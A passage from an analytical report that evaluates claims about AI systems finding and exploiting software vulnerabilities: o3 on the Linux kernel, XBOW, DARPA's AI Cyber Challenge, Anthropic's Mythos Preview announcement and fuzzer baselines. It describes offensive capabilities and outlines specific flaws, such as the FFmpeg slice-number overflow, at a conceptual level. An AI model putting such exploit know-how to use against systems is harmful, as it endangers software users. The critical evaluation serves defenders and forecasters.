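The user would expect about two correct reports and seven false alarms from those runs, and would have to read all nine. When Heelan supplied more code, about 12,000 lines, o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But among the other reports he noticed a flaw he had not known about, in which one connection logs off and frees memory that another is still using. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

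o3 found a real zero-day in important software with a good deal of help from Heelan, who chose the target, selected the code, told the model which type of flaw to look for and recognised the one good report. He realised from the new report that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, a problem already described in some of o3's earlier reports.

Heelan told fellow experts at the time that the machines were not about to replace them, but eight months later he was much less reassuring. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports that agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote over 40 working exploits for a zero-day that an Opus 4.5 agent had found in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Most of the challenges took under an hour, and a typical run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Heelan cautions that QuickJS is far simpler than the equivalent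 code in a browser, and that the exploits relied on known gaps in the defences. Even so, the exploits got past several modern defences at once, which the exploit generators in his thesis mostly could not do.

### XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard, summer 2025

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their systems. HackerOne hosts these programmes and ranks participants. In June 2025 the startup XBOW announced that its automated tester led the US ranking. In August, Waisman (2025) reported in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the tester had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

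CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* explains that HackerOne awards reputation points for the quantity and complexity of resolved bugs, so a hunter can climb the ranking by reporting many modest ones. HackerOne also scores impact on a scale from 1 to 50, and XBOW scored around 17. The company's own figures are consistent with this. Over 90 days, it reported 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity bugs, so two-thirds were medium or low.

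XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* also gives the outcomes of its nearly 1,060 submissions. Companies had resolved 130 and accepted another 303, but had not fixed most of those 303. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable, and most of the rest were awaiting a decision. This contradicts a statement in the same post that the programmes' owners had confirmed every submission. About half of the reports with a decision were accepted as new flaws. If the duplicates were also real, about 72% of the reports with a decision described real flaws.

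XBOW describes its tester as needing no human input. That may be true between giving it a web address and receiving its report, but staff helped work out which targets the rules allowed, built a system to rank them, and reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers adjusted the system. Ordinary software did some of the checking. For example, to confirm a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, XBOW opened the page in a separate browser and checked that the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, credits such checks for its success, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

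The result is good evidence that an AI system could find many real flaws in live websites without seeing their source code, but poor evidence that it matched a skilled person, because a funded company with a large computing budget was competing against individuals. HackerOne later ranked companies separately. XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that the system's bounties did not cover the cost of running it. The company then turned to testing customers' software before release.

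### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge applied the idea of the Cyber Grand Challenge to real software. The seven finalists' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on projects that included Wireshark, a network tool with nearly five million lines of code. The organisers planted most of the flaws. They wrote new flaws modelled on old ones, so that language models could not rely on memorised answers. They also supplied the fuzz targets.

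In the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 22 planted flaws, repaired 15 of them, and found one real flaw that nobody had planted (DARPA, 2024). For the final, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA first gave the total number of planted flaws as 70, so older accounts have lower percentages. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws in the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the contest's data, counts 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them repaired. The percentages rose sharply from the semifinal, but the finalists were also given different problems and looser limits on computing.

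DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is easy to misread because "task" covers several kinds of work. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle of these. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. That overstates the cost for a single system, because several teams often solved the same problem and the money also paid for finding real flaws. Neither figure includes two years of engineers' salaries.

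Only $82,000 of the total was spent on language models, and the rest paid for cloud computing. All seven systems ran fuzzers. Five teams also had models read the code and construct inputs to trigger a suspected flaw, while the other two used models to support the fuzzing.

Zhang and colleagues measured what this combination added by running ordinary fuzzers alone. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of 40 in C code but only 4 of 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. The test favored the fuzzers because they ran only on fuzz targets that could reach a flaw. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the models. For 15 of those 22, however, the contest had pointed the systems to a recent change in the code.

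Reliability decided the ranking, as it had in 2016. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mostly because it kept working after its closest rivals had stopped. Zhang and colleagues observe that a system that only applied standard techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

Repairs were less trustworthy than discoveries. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple repair agents a proof of each flaw, then had experts read every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. One patch stopped a crash but made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges. About 80% of the best finalists' patches were correct, but two other finalists got less than a third of theirs right.

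After the final, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *OSS-CRS* (2026) explains that outsiders found the systems much harder to use because each depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. The OSS-CRS team moved Atlantis to a framework that people can run on their own machines, and it found ten new bugs in eight projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted the framework in spring 2026, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*.

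### Has the lag to ordinary use shortened?

| Milestone | Claim | Conditions | Released | Wide use by defenders | Use by attackers | Failed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen known flaws, April 2024 | GPT-4 can exploit most of them | Description and web search | Paper, with the prompt on request | No sign of it | No clear case | Finding is harder than exploiting |
| Naptime, June 2024 | Better tools raise scores up to 20-fold | Small programs that always contain a flaw | Description of the method | Google's own successor project | No clear case | None found |
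| o3 on Linux, May 2025 | A model can find a new kernel flaw | Expert chose the code and type of flaw | Prompts, and a model anyone could buy | No counts | No counts | None definite enough to test |
| XBOW, summer 2025 | Matches human bug hunters | Selected websites, human review | Commercial service | Some customers, no counts | No clear case | AI will struggle with logic flaws |
| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Machines can find and repair flaws unaided | Mostly planted flaws, fuzz targets supplied | All seven systems | Mainly the finalists, by 2026 | No clear case | Defenders can use the tools immediately |

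The two DARPA contests offer the most direct comparison. Mayhem competed in the 2016 final, but there is no evidence of its wide use until 2020. Within about seven months of the 2025 final, the finalists had found 83 flaws in real projects. But they were running their own systems for DARPA's prize money, which is much easier than getting strangers to adopt them. Microsoft likewise used SAGE on its own products as soon as it had built the tool.

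Evidence of adoption by outside organisations is mixed. Theori, which finished third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not see how the system would fit their equipment, some trusted their existing staff, and others could not get permission. The Brookings commentary on the 2016 contest had predicted similar obstacles.

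For people who search for flaws professionally, the lag has probably shortened a lot. Reusing Shellphish's machine in 2017 required getting dozens of components working, while repeating Heelan's experiment in May 2025 required an OpenAI account and his prompts, and switching to a newer model would bring any later improvement. The same is true for attackers, and the AI-run attacks reported in 2025 relied on a general-purpose model. However, I infer this from how easy the tools are to get and use, and nobody seems to have counted how many researchers changed their habits, or when.

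### The doubts of 2024, two years on

In April 2024, Rohlf wrote that there was little evidence language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. This was fair at the time, but evidence of discovery came within 13 months, when o3 found the kernel flaw, and evidence of exploitation within 21, when Heelan published his QuickJS results. The 2008 doubts about patch-based exploits had lasted much longer.

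Meta's conclusion also soon became outdated, although its researchers had limited it to models "in their present states". Google's team had said what would have to change, and by May 2025 Heelan thought it had changed. Few of the sceptics made predictions with dates, so the main mistake was assuming that the limits would last, which their readers often did. By April 2026 the security expert Thomas Ptacek expected that much serious vulnerability research would soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days (quoted in Willison, 2026).

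Fang and colleagues concluded that finding flaws is harder than exploiting them, which also failed as a general rule. They based this mostly on web flaws that take a few lines to exploit. Mythos Preview later found remotely reachable flaws in Linux harder to exploit than to find.

In 2025, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that loopholes in a company's workflow are very hard for an AI to find, because it has to understand what the application is for. But less than a year later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that AI had been particularly useful for finding logic flaws. They may not have been describing quite the same kind of flaw, since a loophole in a company's refund process can be harder to recognise than a missing check in its code.

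Rohlf also claimed that language models could help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than they help attackers. No result from 2024 or 2025 tests this claim, because they all measured how well a system found, exploited or repaired flaws, not how much defenders or attackers gained.

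## Taking an announcement apart: what is claimed, what is shown and how the examples were chosen

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic made a larger claim than any of these groups had. It said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser, and that it had already found thousands of serious flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited access to selected companies and open-source developers so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

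Most of the evidence is in the technical post by Carlini and colleagues, which is fairly open about its conditions but mixes claims of very different strength. Press coverage added more claims. Axios interviewed the head of Anthropic's red team on launch day and wrote in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model can find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", while the post gives "thousands". Both could be true, because the post counts only flaws that the model rated high or critical, and because "can find" is a prediction while the post's "have identified" is a count. Anyone who quotes either number needs to know this difference.

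### Sorting the statements

For each statement, it helps to ask what the model achieved and what an outsider could check. The post describes the model finding and exploiting flaws, and chaining several of them into one attack. The next month, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this combination of skills had concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests. The post also claims that the model did most of this with no human help after the first prompt.

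| Achievement | Open to inspection in April | Measured only by Anthropic | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD | 595 lesser crashes from about 7,000 starting points | Thousands of flaws rated high or critical |
| Exploiting | FreeBSD takeover, explained step by step | 181 Firefox exploits, ten full takeovers of test targets | Exploits for every major browser and most other operating systems |
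| Chaining | An attack on Linux that combines two old flaws | No separate score | Nearly a dozen Linux chains, one browser chain of four flaws |
| Working unaided | The prompts and the set-up, in outline | Statements about particular runs | Records of the runs |

The withheld column is by far the largest. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic gave no details of them.

The bottom row is the hardest to check, even for flaws that are now public. Anyone can confirm that OpenBSD contained the flaw, but only the records of the runs would show how much the model did by itself, and the post does not include them. The post's introduction credits Mythos Preview with a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped two layers of confinement. But a later passage says that the model built the first stage of its browser exploits alone, and that in at least two cases Anthropic's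 researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. They don't say how many engineers tried. The anecdote is important because it shows that the model needed little expertise from its user on those occasions, but it gives no success rate.

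The FreeBSD exploit is the most complete public example. The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found the 17-year-old overflow and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger full control of a server. Another company had already shown that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw with human guidance. The difference on this flaw was therefore that the new model worked without guidance, and the main evidence for that is Anthropic's word.

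### The numbers and their conditions

The most widely repeated result comes from Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic asked it to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. On the same task, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway to control of the program in 29 more attempts. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a commentary on the announcement, gives the success rates as 72% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.6, which implies that Mythos Preview made about 250 attempts.

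181 is the number of successful attempts, and many of them must have used the same flaw, because Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*). Mozilla had fixed the flaws used in the test by the next version of the browser. According to a footnote, the exploits ran against an imitation of one Firefox process, without the sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need at least one more flaw to get through the sandbox.

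Critics focused on the footnote. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites a researcher who pointed out that the test had common security features switched off and used flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. Both points are right, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview could break into Firefox 72% of the time. But Opus 4.6 had the same advantages and almost always failed. Luck cannot plausibly explain 181 successes against 2, so the result is strong evidence that the newer model was much better at one step, writing exploits for known flaws.

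A second internal test used about a thousand open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz already covers. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

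Ten takeovers in about 7,000 runs is a rate of one in 700. With so few successes, another set of runs under the same conditions might easily have produced six or fifteen. The test is still the best of Anthropic's own measurements, because the post gives the number of runs, each target got a single try, and all ten targets were fully up to date. The newer model caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as the older ones, but takeovers rose from none to ten. The test did not address whether an attacker could reach the same code in a finished product.

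For a third result, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of those, or over 20% of the original list. The researchers then selected the two successes that they thought best showed the model's abilities. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took under a day and cost under $2,000. Both exploits need a permission that most well-secured machines switch off. In a few cases the model also referred to exploits published by other people, although the researchers doubt that memory explains the two they described.

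The post also reports failures. Mythos Preview produced no remote exploit for Linux. It also found a flaw that lets a program inside a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, crossing the kind of barrier that separates customers in a data centre, but it could not build a working exploit from the flaw. These failures show the limits of what the model could do in April 2026. They also make the post more credible, though Anthropic chose which failures to mention, as it did with the successes.

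### What a $50 discovery cost

The announcement's best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw depended on two mistakes in the code that tracks which data another computer has received. A stranger could send a number so far out of range that a faulty comparison placed it both below one limit and above a higher one, and the machine then crashed. Either mistake alone was harmless, so the flaw was subtle. It allowed an attacker to crash a machine repeatedly, but not to take it over.

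The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand that Anthropic made on OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. Calling this a $50 discovery leaves out the money spent on the other runs.

Cherry-picking means presenting the best results from a larger set as though they were typical. The arithmetic that made o3's 8% success rate useful also makes this easy to do, even by accident. In general, if each of k independent runs succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

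1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each run (p) and the lab makes 1,000 runs (k), the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A lab that can afford 1,000 runs will therefore usually get an impressive example from a model that almost always fails. A lab that makes 1,000 runs on each of fifty projects is almost certain to get one.

The reverse calculation, from one success back to p, gives a very vague answer. The standard exact method finds every value of p under which one success in 1,000 runs would be unsurprising (a 95% confidence interval). At $20 a run, the range looks like this:

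| Chance of success per run | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs | Average spending per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40,000 (low end) | 2.5% | $800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (best estimate) | 63% | $20,000 |
| 1 in 180 (high end) | 99.6% | $3,600 |

The two ends differ by a factor of more than 200. One success is enough to show that the model can find such a flaw, but not enough to estimate what the next one will cost.

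Even this range depends on the doubtful assumption that every run had the same chance of finding the flaw. The copies of the model started on different files, so perhaps only a few looked closely at the one with the flaw, in which case the model may have been quite good at spotting it. The post doesn't give the number of runs per file, which would settle much of the argument over whether the find came from skill or from many attempts. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were forty, the average was $500 each, before anyone outside had checked them.

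If a machine can confirm the successes, as it can with crashes, the 999 failed runs cost little more than money. Failed runs are a much bigger problem when they produce plausible false reports that somebody has to read, as o3's did with the Linux kernel.

Anthropic also had to leave out flaws that maintainers had not yet repaired, and Carlini and colleagues say that the zero-day exploits they could discuss were the simplest. So although the public examples were better than a typical run, they may have been worse than the best of the withheld work.

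### Why 198 reviews could not settle the severity of thousands

For the withheld flaws, the post relies on a sample of 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the rest, they would have over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands more rated high. Tom's Hardware objected in the headline of *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the claim of thousands relies on just 198 reviews.

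The number of reviews is not really the trouble. For a random sample, the usual 95% interval would be

0.89 ± 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.89 ± 0.04

or about 85% to 93%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the formula covers only the luck of the draw, and Anthropic did not draw these reports at random. It sorted every finding and sent the ones it considered most severe to the reviewers.

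Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 5,000 reports and sends the 198 clearest to reviewers, who agree with the model on 89% of those but would agree on only 60% of the rest. The true rate across all 5,000 is then about 61%, far outside the interval. Reviewing 1,980 equally clear reports would shrink the interval to 0.89 ± 0.01, but the estimate would still be too high. Even a small random sample of the reports that nobody had planned to review would help.

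In this case the overall figure held up. By November the outside firms had rated 1,868 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and their ratings matched Claude's exactly 88.0% of the time (Anthropic, 2026). But agreement was much lower for the 302 findings Claude had rated critical. The firms upheld only 170 of those ratings, or 56%. They raised 19 other findings to critical, for a total of 189. The overall agreement stayed high because most of the findings were in the "high" category, where the firms agreed 96% of the time. If April's findings followed the same pattern, the "over a thousand" critical flaws would have been nearer 600.

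Agreement about severity also doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie, complains that the public had seen "a highlight reel" and did not know how often the model flagged sound code. April's post indeed gave no such rate for the model's unfiltered output. It reported no false positives so far among the FFmpeg findings, but those were memory flaws that a crash detector had checked.

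### What the published hashes prove

Carlini and colleagues published fifteen hashes to make up for some of the missing evidence. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string, in this case 56 characters. Changing one letter of the document produces a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to construct two documents that share one. Anthropic can therefore publish the string now and the document later, and anyone can run the function on the document to check that it produces the same string.

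A match proves that Anthropic had that exact document when it published the hash, but not that the document is true, that its exploit works or that a model wrote it. Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that the files could be empty. Outsiders can judge the contents only once they have the files.

A lab could also misuse hashes by publishing a hundred, revealing the documents behind the ten that turned out well and never mentioning the others. A fixed list and a deadline prevent this. Anthropic published a fixed list and promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. The list has fifteen hashes, but six of them belong to just three cases, each with a report and a matching exploit, so it covers about a dozen of the thousands of cases claimed.

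For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, the day of the announcement, the 135 days ended on 20 August 2026. But that period starts when the maintainers get the report, and the post doesn't give those dates, so outsiders cannot work out when each document was due. On 17 July the post still showed all fifteen hashes and no links. Most of the documents were probably not due yet. One seems late by what Anthropic describes as the usual convention, which is to publish details around 45 days after a repair. It concerned a flaw in a cryptography library that became public on 7 April, so the details would have been due in late May.

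There seems to be no public account of which documents Anthropic published on time. By November, its dashboard listed repaired flaws in the virtual machine software Firecracker, in FreeBSD and in the cryptography library Botan that fit three of April's descriptions. This resemblance is weaker evidence than a matching hash. The dashboard uses a longer hash of a differently formatted file, so its files cannot be checked against April's hashes. Anthropic would have to publish the original documents to make that check possible.

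The dashboard's ledger is better designed in other respects. It had 7,349 entries by November, and under Anthropic's rules, hashes stay on the list permanently and withdrawn ones are labeled, so readers can count how many claims the company has dropped. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public. Readers also depend on Anthropic to keep the ledger complete. When VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined it in June, the FreeBSD flaw from the announcement was missing, though it has since appeared.

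### A reason to boast and a reason to keep quiet

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the announcement. The organisations best placed to use Mythos Preview were also potential customers, and the company offered them $100 million in usage credits, along with $4 million in donations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the successor model's release in a product called Claude Security and a $35 million fund for open-source software. Tom's Hardware describes the warnings as a familiar marketing method and says OpenAI did something similar in 2019.

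Anthropic also had a real duty to keep quiet, because publishing details of thousands of unrepaired flaws would have given attackers a list of targets. The 90-day disclosure convention is much older than AI labs' interest in security. Confidentiality agreements kept Anthropic's partners silent until May. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that, according to Anthropic, the partners had asked for these agreements.

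An honest lab and an exaggerating one would have withheld the same details in April, but they should behave differently once the deadlines pass and the honest lab can publish what it withheld.

Anthropic could safely have disclosed from the start how many runs it made on each project, what it spent in total, how the 198 reports were chosen and how many candidate findings its reviewers rejected. The duty of confidentiality covers only the details of flaws, and none of this information would help anyone attack a computer. Schneier and Lie want disclosure of such aggregate figures to be mandatory, and their criticism is much harder to answer than the complaint about missing details. Anthropic has since added the share of reviewed findings that proved real to its dashboard.

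Newport goes further, concluding that the public should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independently verifies them. He notes that only two months earlier, Anthropic had announced over 500 zero-days from Opus 4.6 in nearly the same words. His caution about headlines is sensible, but his rule would have misled a forecaster here. Anthropic would have been unwise to invent flaws, because it was reporting them to maintainers who could check the code, and several of the partners with access to the model were competitors. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models.

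Commercial incentives are more likely to affect which true results a lab shows and how it summarises them than to make it report false ones. It is therefore reasonable to believe the specific, checkable examples almost fully and internal measurements under their stated conditions, but to be more sceptical of any suggestion that the examples are typical. Extrapolations to the withheld flaws deserve the most scepticism, as the critical ratings showed.

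### Questions for the next announcement

- Did the model find flaws, exploit them, chain them, or break into a defended network?
- What did people supply, such as the target, the file, the type of flaw or help partway through?
- Which defences did the test leave out?
- How many runs, on how many projects and at what total cost, produced each example?
- How did the previous model do under identical conditions?
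- Who confirmed the findings, and who chose which ones they saw?
- How many false alarms were there before any filtering?
- Does safety require the lab to withhold what it is withholding, and on what date will it publish?

Axios reported on 7 April that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. Later that month, Schneier and Lie wrote that OpenAI considered its new GPT-5.4-Cyber too dangerous for general release. Their single sentence reports a decision about who gets access and answers none of the questions above. A lab could make that decision because of test results, caution or publicity. A forecaster should barely change an estimate based on that sentence, and should look for the tests in OpenAI's own account.

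Even careful writers drop conditions when they summarise. In the same essay, Schneier and Lie say that Mythos Preview turned flaws it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. But Opus 4.6 had found those flaws, and the essay leaves out that the attacks worked on a copy of the browser with no sandbox.

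## Comparing with fuzzers, earlier models and human researchers on equal terms

A claim of progress needs a baseline, which is what an existing tool, an earlier model or a person achieves on the same task with the same resources. Anthropic's April post has a reasonable baseline for exploits, since Opus 4.6 attempted the same Firefox test as Mythos Preview. For fuzzers, the post relies on their past results instead. Carlini and colleagues write that the FFmpeg flaw "has been missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code", and they see this as a sign of a qualitative difference between advanced language models and older methods.

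### What "missed by every fuzzer" can mean

Fuzzers can miss a flaw for at least four reasons. They may not have run for long enough. There may be no fuzz target that reaches the faulty code. A fuzzer may reach the code but never generate the unusual input that triggers the flaw. Or the flaw may not cause a crash, as with the login page that accepts a blank password, so a fuzzer could trigger it repeatedly without reporting it.

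A model deserves little credit for finding a flaw missed by a fuzzer that ran too briefly or had no fuzz target, because more computers or an afternoon of an engineer's time might have let the fuzzer find it too. The model deserves much more credit if triggering the flaw takes an input that fuzzers cannot build, or if the flaw never causes a crash.

Automated tests missed the FFmpeg flaw because they didn't produce the input that triggers it. They had run the faulty line five million times, according to a figure from Anthropic that PiunikaWeb (2026) repeats, and the flaw crashes the program when triggered. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The largest number the table can hold is 65,535, which the programmers used to mean "no slice". If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one gets that reserved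 number. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

Besides files that reach new code, AFL keeps those that run the same code noticeably more often. But it stops distinguishing counts at 128, so it treats a file with 20,000 slices much like one with 200. It would reach 65,536 slices only by luck, so another year of fuzzing would probably not have helped. An engineer who suspected the problem could have programmed a fuzzer to repeat slices many thousands of times, but suspecting it was the hard part, and the model did that. The evidence therefore shows only that the fuzzers people had run missed the flaw, not that fuzzing could not find it.

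The two methods also overlap. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a report on another flaw in the same library, credits the discovery to Mythos Preview but describes the file that triggers the flaw as fuzzer-generated. An agent with a terminal can run a fuzzer itself, and a flaw it finds that way counts for both methods.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Google's work on Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, includes the best-documented attempt to find out why fuzzers had missed a flaw that a model found. In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a series of recent changes to the database engine SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed. This technique, variant analysis, gives the model a concrete place to start.

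One run began with a large change to the way SQLite plans its searches. The agent tried to adapt the test that came with the change, but the test needed a missing extension. It then tried to exercise the same code with a built-in feature that generates series of numbers, and triggered a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. As in FFmpeg, the cause was a number with a special meaning. SQLite used −1 in place of a column's position in one case, and a function that did not allow for this wrote to memory before the start of an array. The team thought the flaw was probably exploitable. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

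A single short query caused the crash, so the team asked why years of fuzzing had not found the flaw. OSS-Fuzz had compiled SQLite without the affected feature, and another fuzz target contained an older version of the function, which did not have the flaw. A third set-up could have reached the flaw, but few people seemed to use it.

A missing fuzz target does not seem to fully explain why fuzzing missed the flaw. The team ran AFL on the same program that the agent had used, with starting inputs that contained the two necessary keywords, and AFL did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary did not solve the problem. The team concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if one of its starting inputs was already very close to the input that causes the crash.

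Few announcements include a test like this, but the terms were not equal. The 150 hours of fuzzing would take a single processor about six days. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had more than 25,000 machines fuzzing its own and open-source software by 2020, and together they could do the same work in about 22 seconds. Google Project Zero did not give the agent's cost or the number of failed runs. It also acknowledged that AFL suits database queries badly, because SQLite rejects most altered queries as meaningless. A fuzzer designed around the query language's grammar would have been a stronger comparison, which is presumably why the team expected a purpose-built fuzzer to do at least as well as Big Sleep.

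In 2025 Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. Google announced in *A summer of security* that the agent had also found a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers. Google said it believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack. Its threat researchers had supplied information for that search. SecurityWeek reports that Google refused to share further technical details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the researchers had already done.

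By 2026 Google was running Big Sleep every 24 hours on changes to Chrome, along with CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that this stopped over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production in May. Google also fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined, but other agents, fuzzers and outside researchers contributed to that total, so the smaller number is a better measure of Big Sleep. Google still finds fuzzing especially good at catching bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the browser.

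Models miss flaws too. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a rival system that started from a flaw Big Sleep had found in Chrome's JavaScript engine and discovered a closely related flaw in another part of the engine. Big Sleep had apparently overlooked this second flaw.

### Rules from fuzzing research

People who compare fuzzers with each other have had similar problems for years. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found faults in every evaluation. They then spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time comparing AFL with an improved version, AFLFast, and showed that such faults can change the result. Four of their findings, the first three from a small utility called nm, lead to rules:

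- In one run each, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. The medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Researchers should therefore repeat each trial and use a statistical test.
- With one set of starting inputs, AFL was ahead after 6 hours and AFLFast after 24. Both tools need the same budget, and enough of it.
- With an empty file as the starting input, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes. With a small non-empty file it found 24, and AFL found 23. A fair test tries several starting inputs.
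- In another utility, AFL's usual method of removing duplicates left 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs, and nine repairs stopped them all. Researchers should count distinct flaws instead of crashes.

The choice of programs also mattered, since AFLFast had no significant advantage on the two image-processing programs. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) summarizes the advice as 30 trials of 24 hours each, and notes that none of the studies it lists ran that many trials.

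Anthropic's internal test on OSS-Fuzz projects follows some of these rules. It covered roughly a thousand projects, while the median paper in the 2018 survey used seven real programs. But each model made only one attempt at each entry point, and the published results don't compare the models with a fuzzer. Anthropic also counted crashes, and with about seven entry points per project, several of Mythos Preview's 595 less severe crashes could come from one flaw in shared code.

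### Why a new tool does well on old code

Even a perfectly run comparison can mislead if one tool has already searched the code for years. Böhme and Falk found that more machines make a fuzzer find the same flaws faster, in proportion, but that each additional flaw costs exponentially more. If every doubling of the machines reveals one more flaw, the number of additional flaws found with m times as many machines is

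k = log₂ m, so m = 2ᵏ

Ten more flaws then take 1,024 times as many machines, and twenty take over a million times as many.

This is probably because flaws differ enormously in how many inputs trigger them. A fuzzer soon finds a flaw that one input in a million triggers. If only one in ten million triggers it, finding it takes ten times as long on average, and the fuzzer spends most of that time on inputs that lead to nothing new.

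The evidence comes from over four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Böhme and Falk estimated results for larger clusters by rescaling the recorded times, assuming that twice as many machines do the same work in half the time. Real machines lose some effort to coordination, so a real cluster would need more machines than they estimated. The logarithmic curve fits very well, but the vulnerability data cover fewer than ten additional vulnerabilities, so the curve's accuracy at Google's scale is less certain.

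They still give an example at that scale, in which 25,000 machines find nothing new in a month and 2.5 million then find five critical flaws, which Google repairs. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

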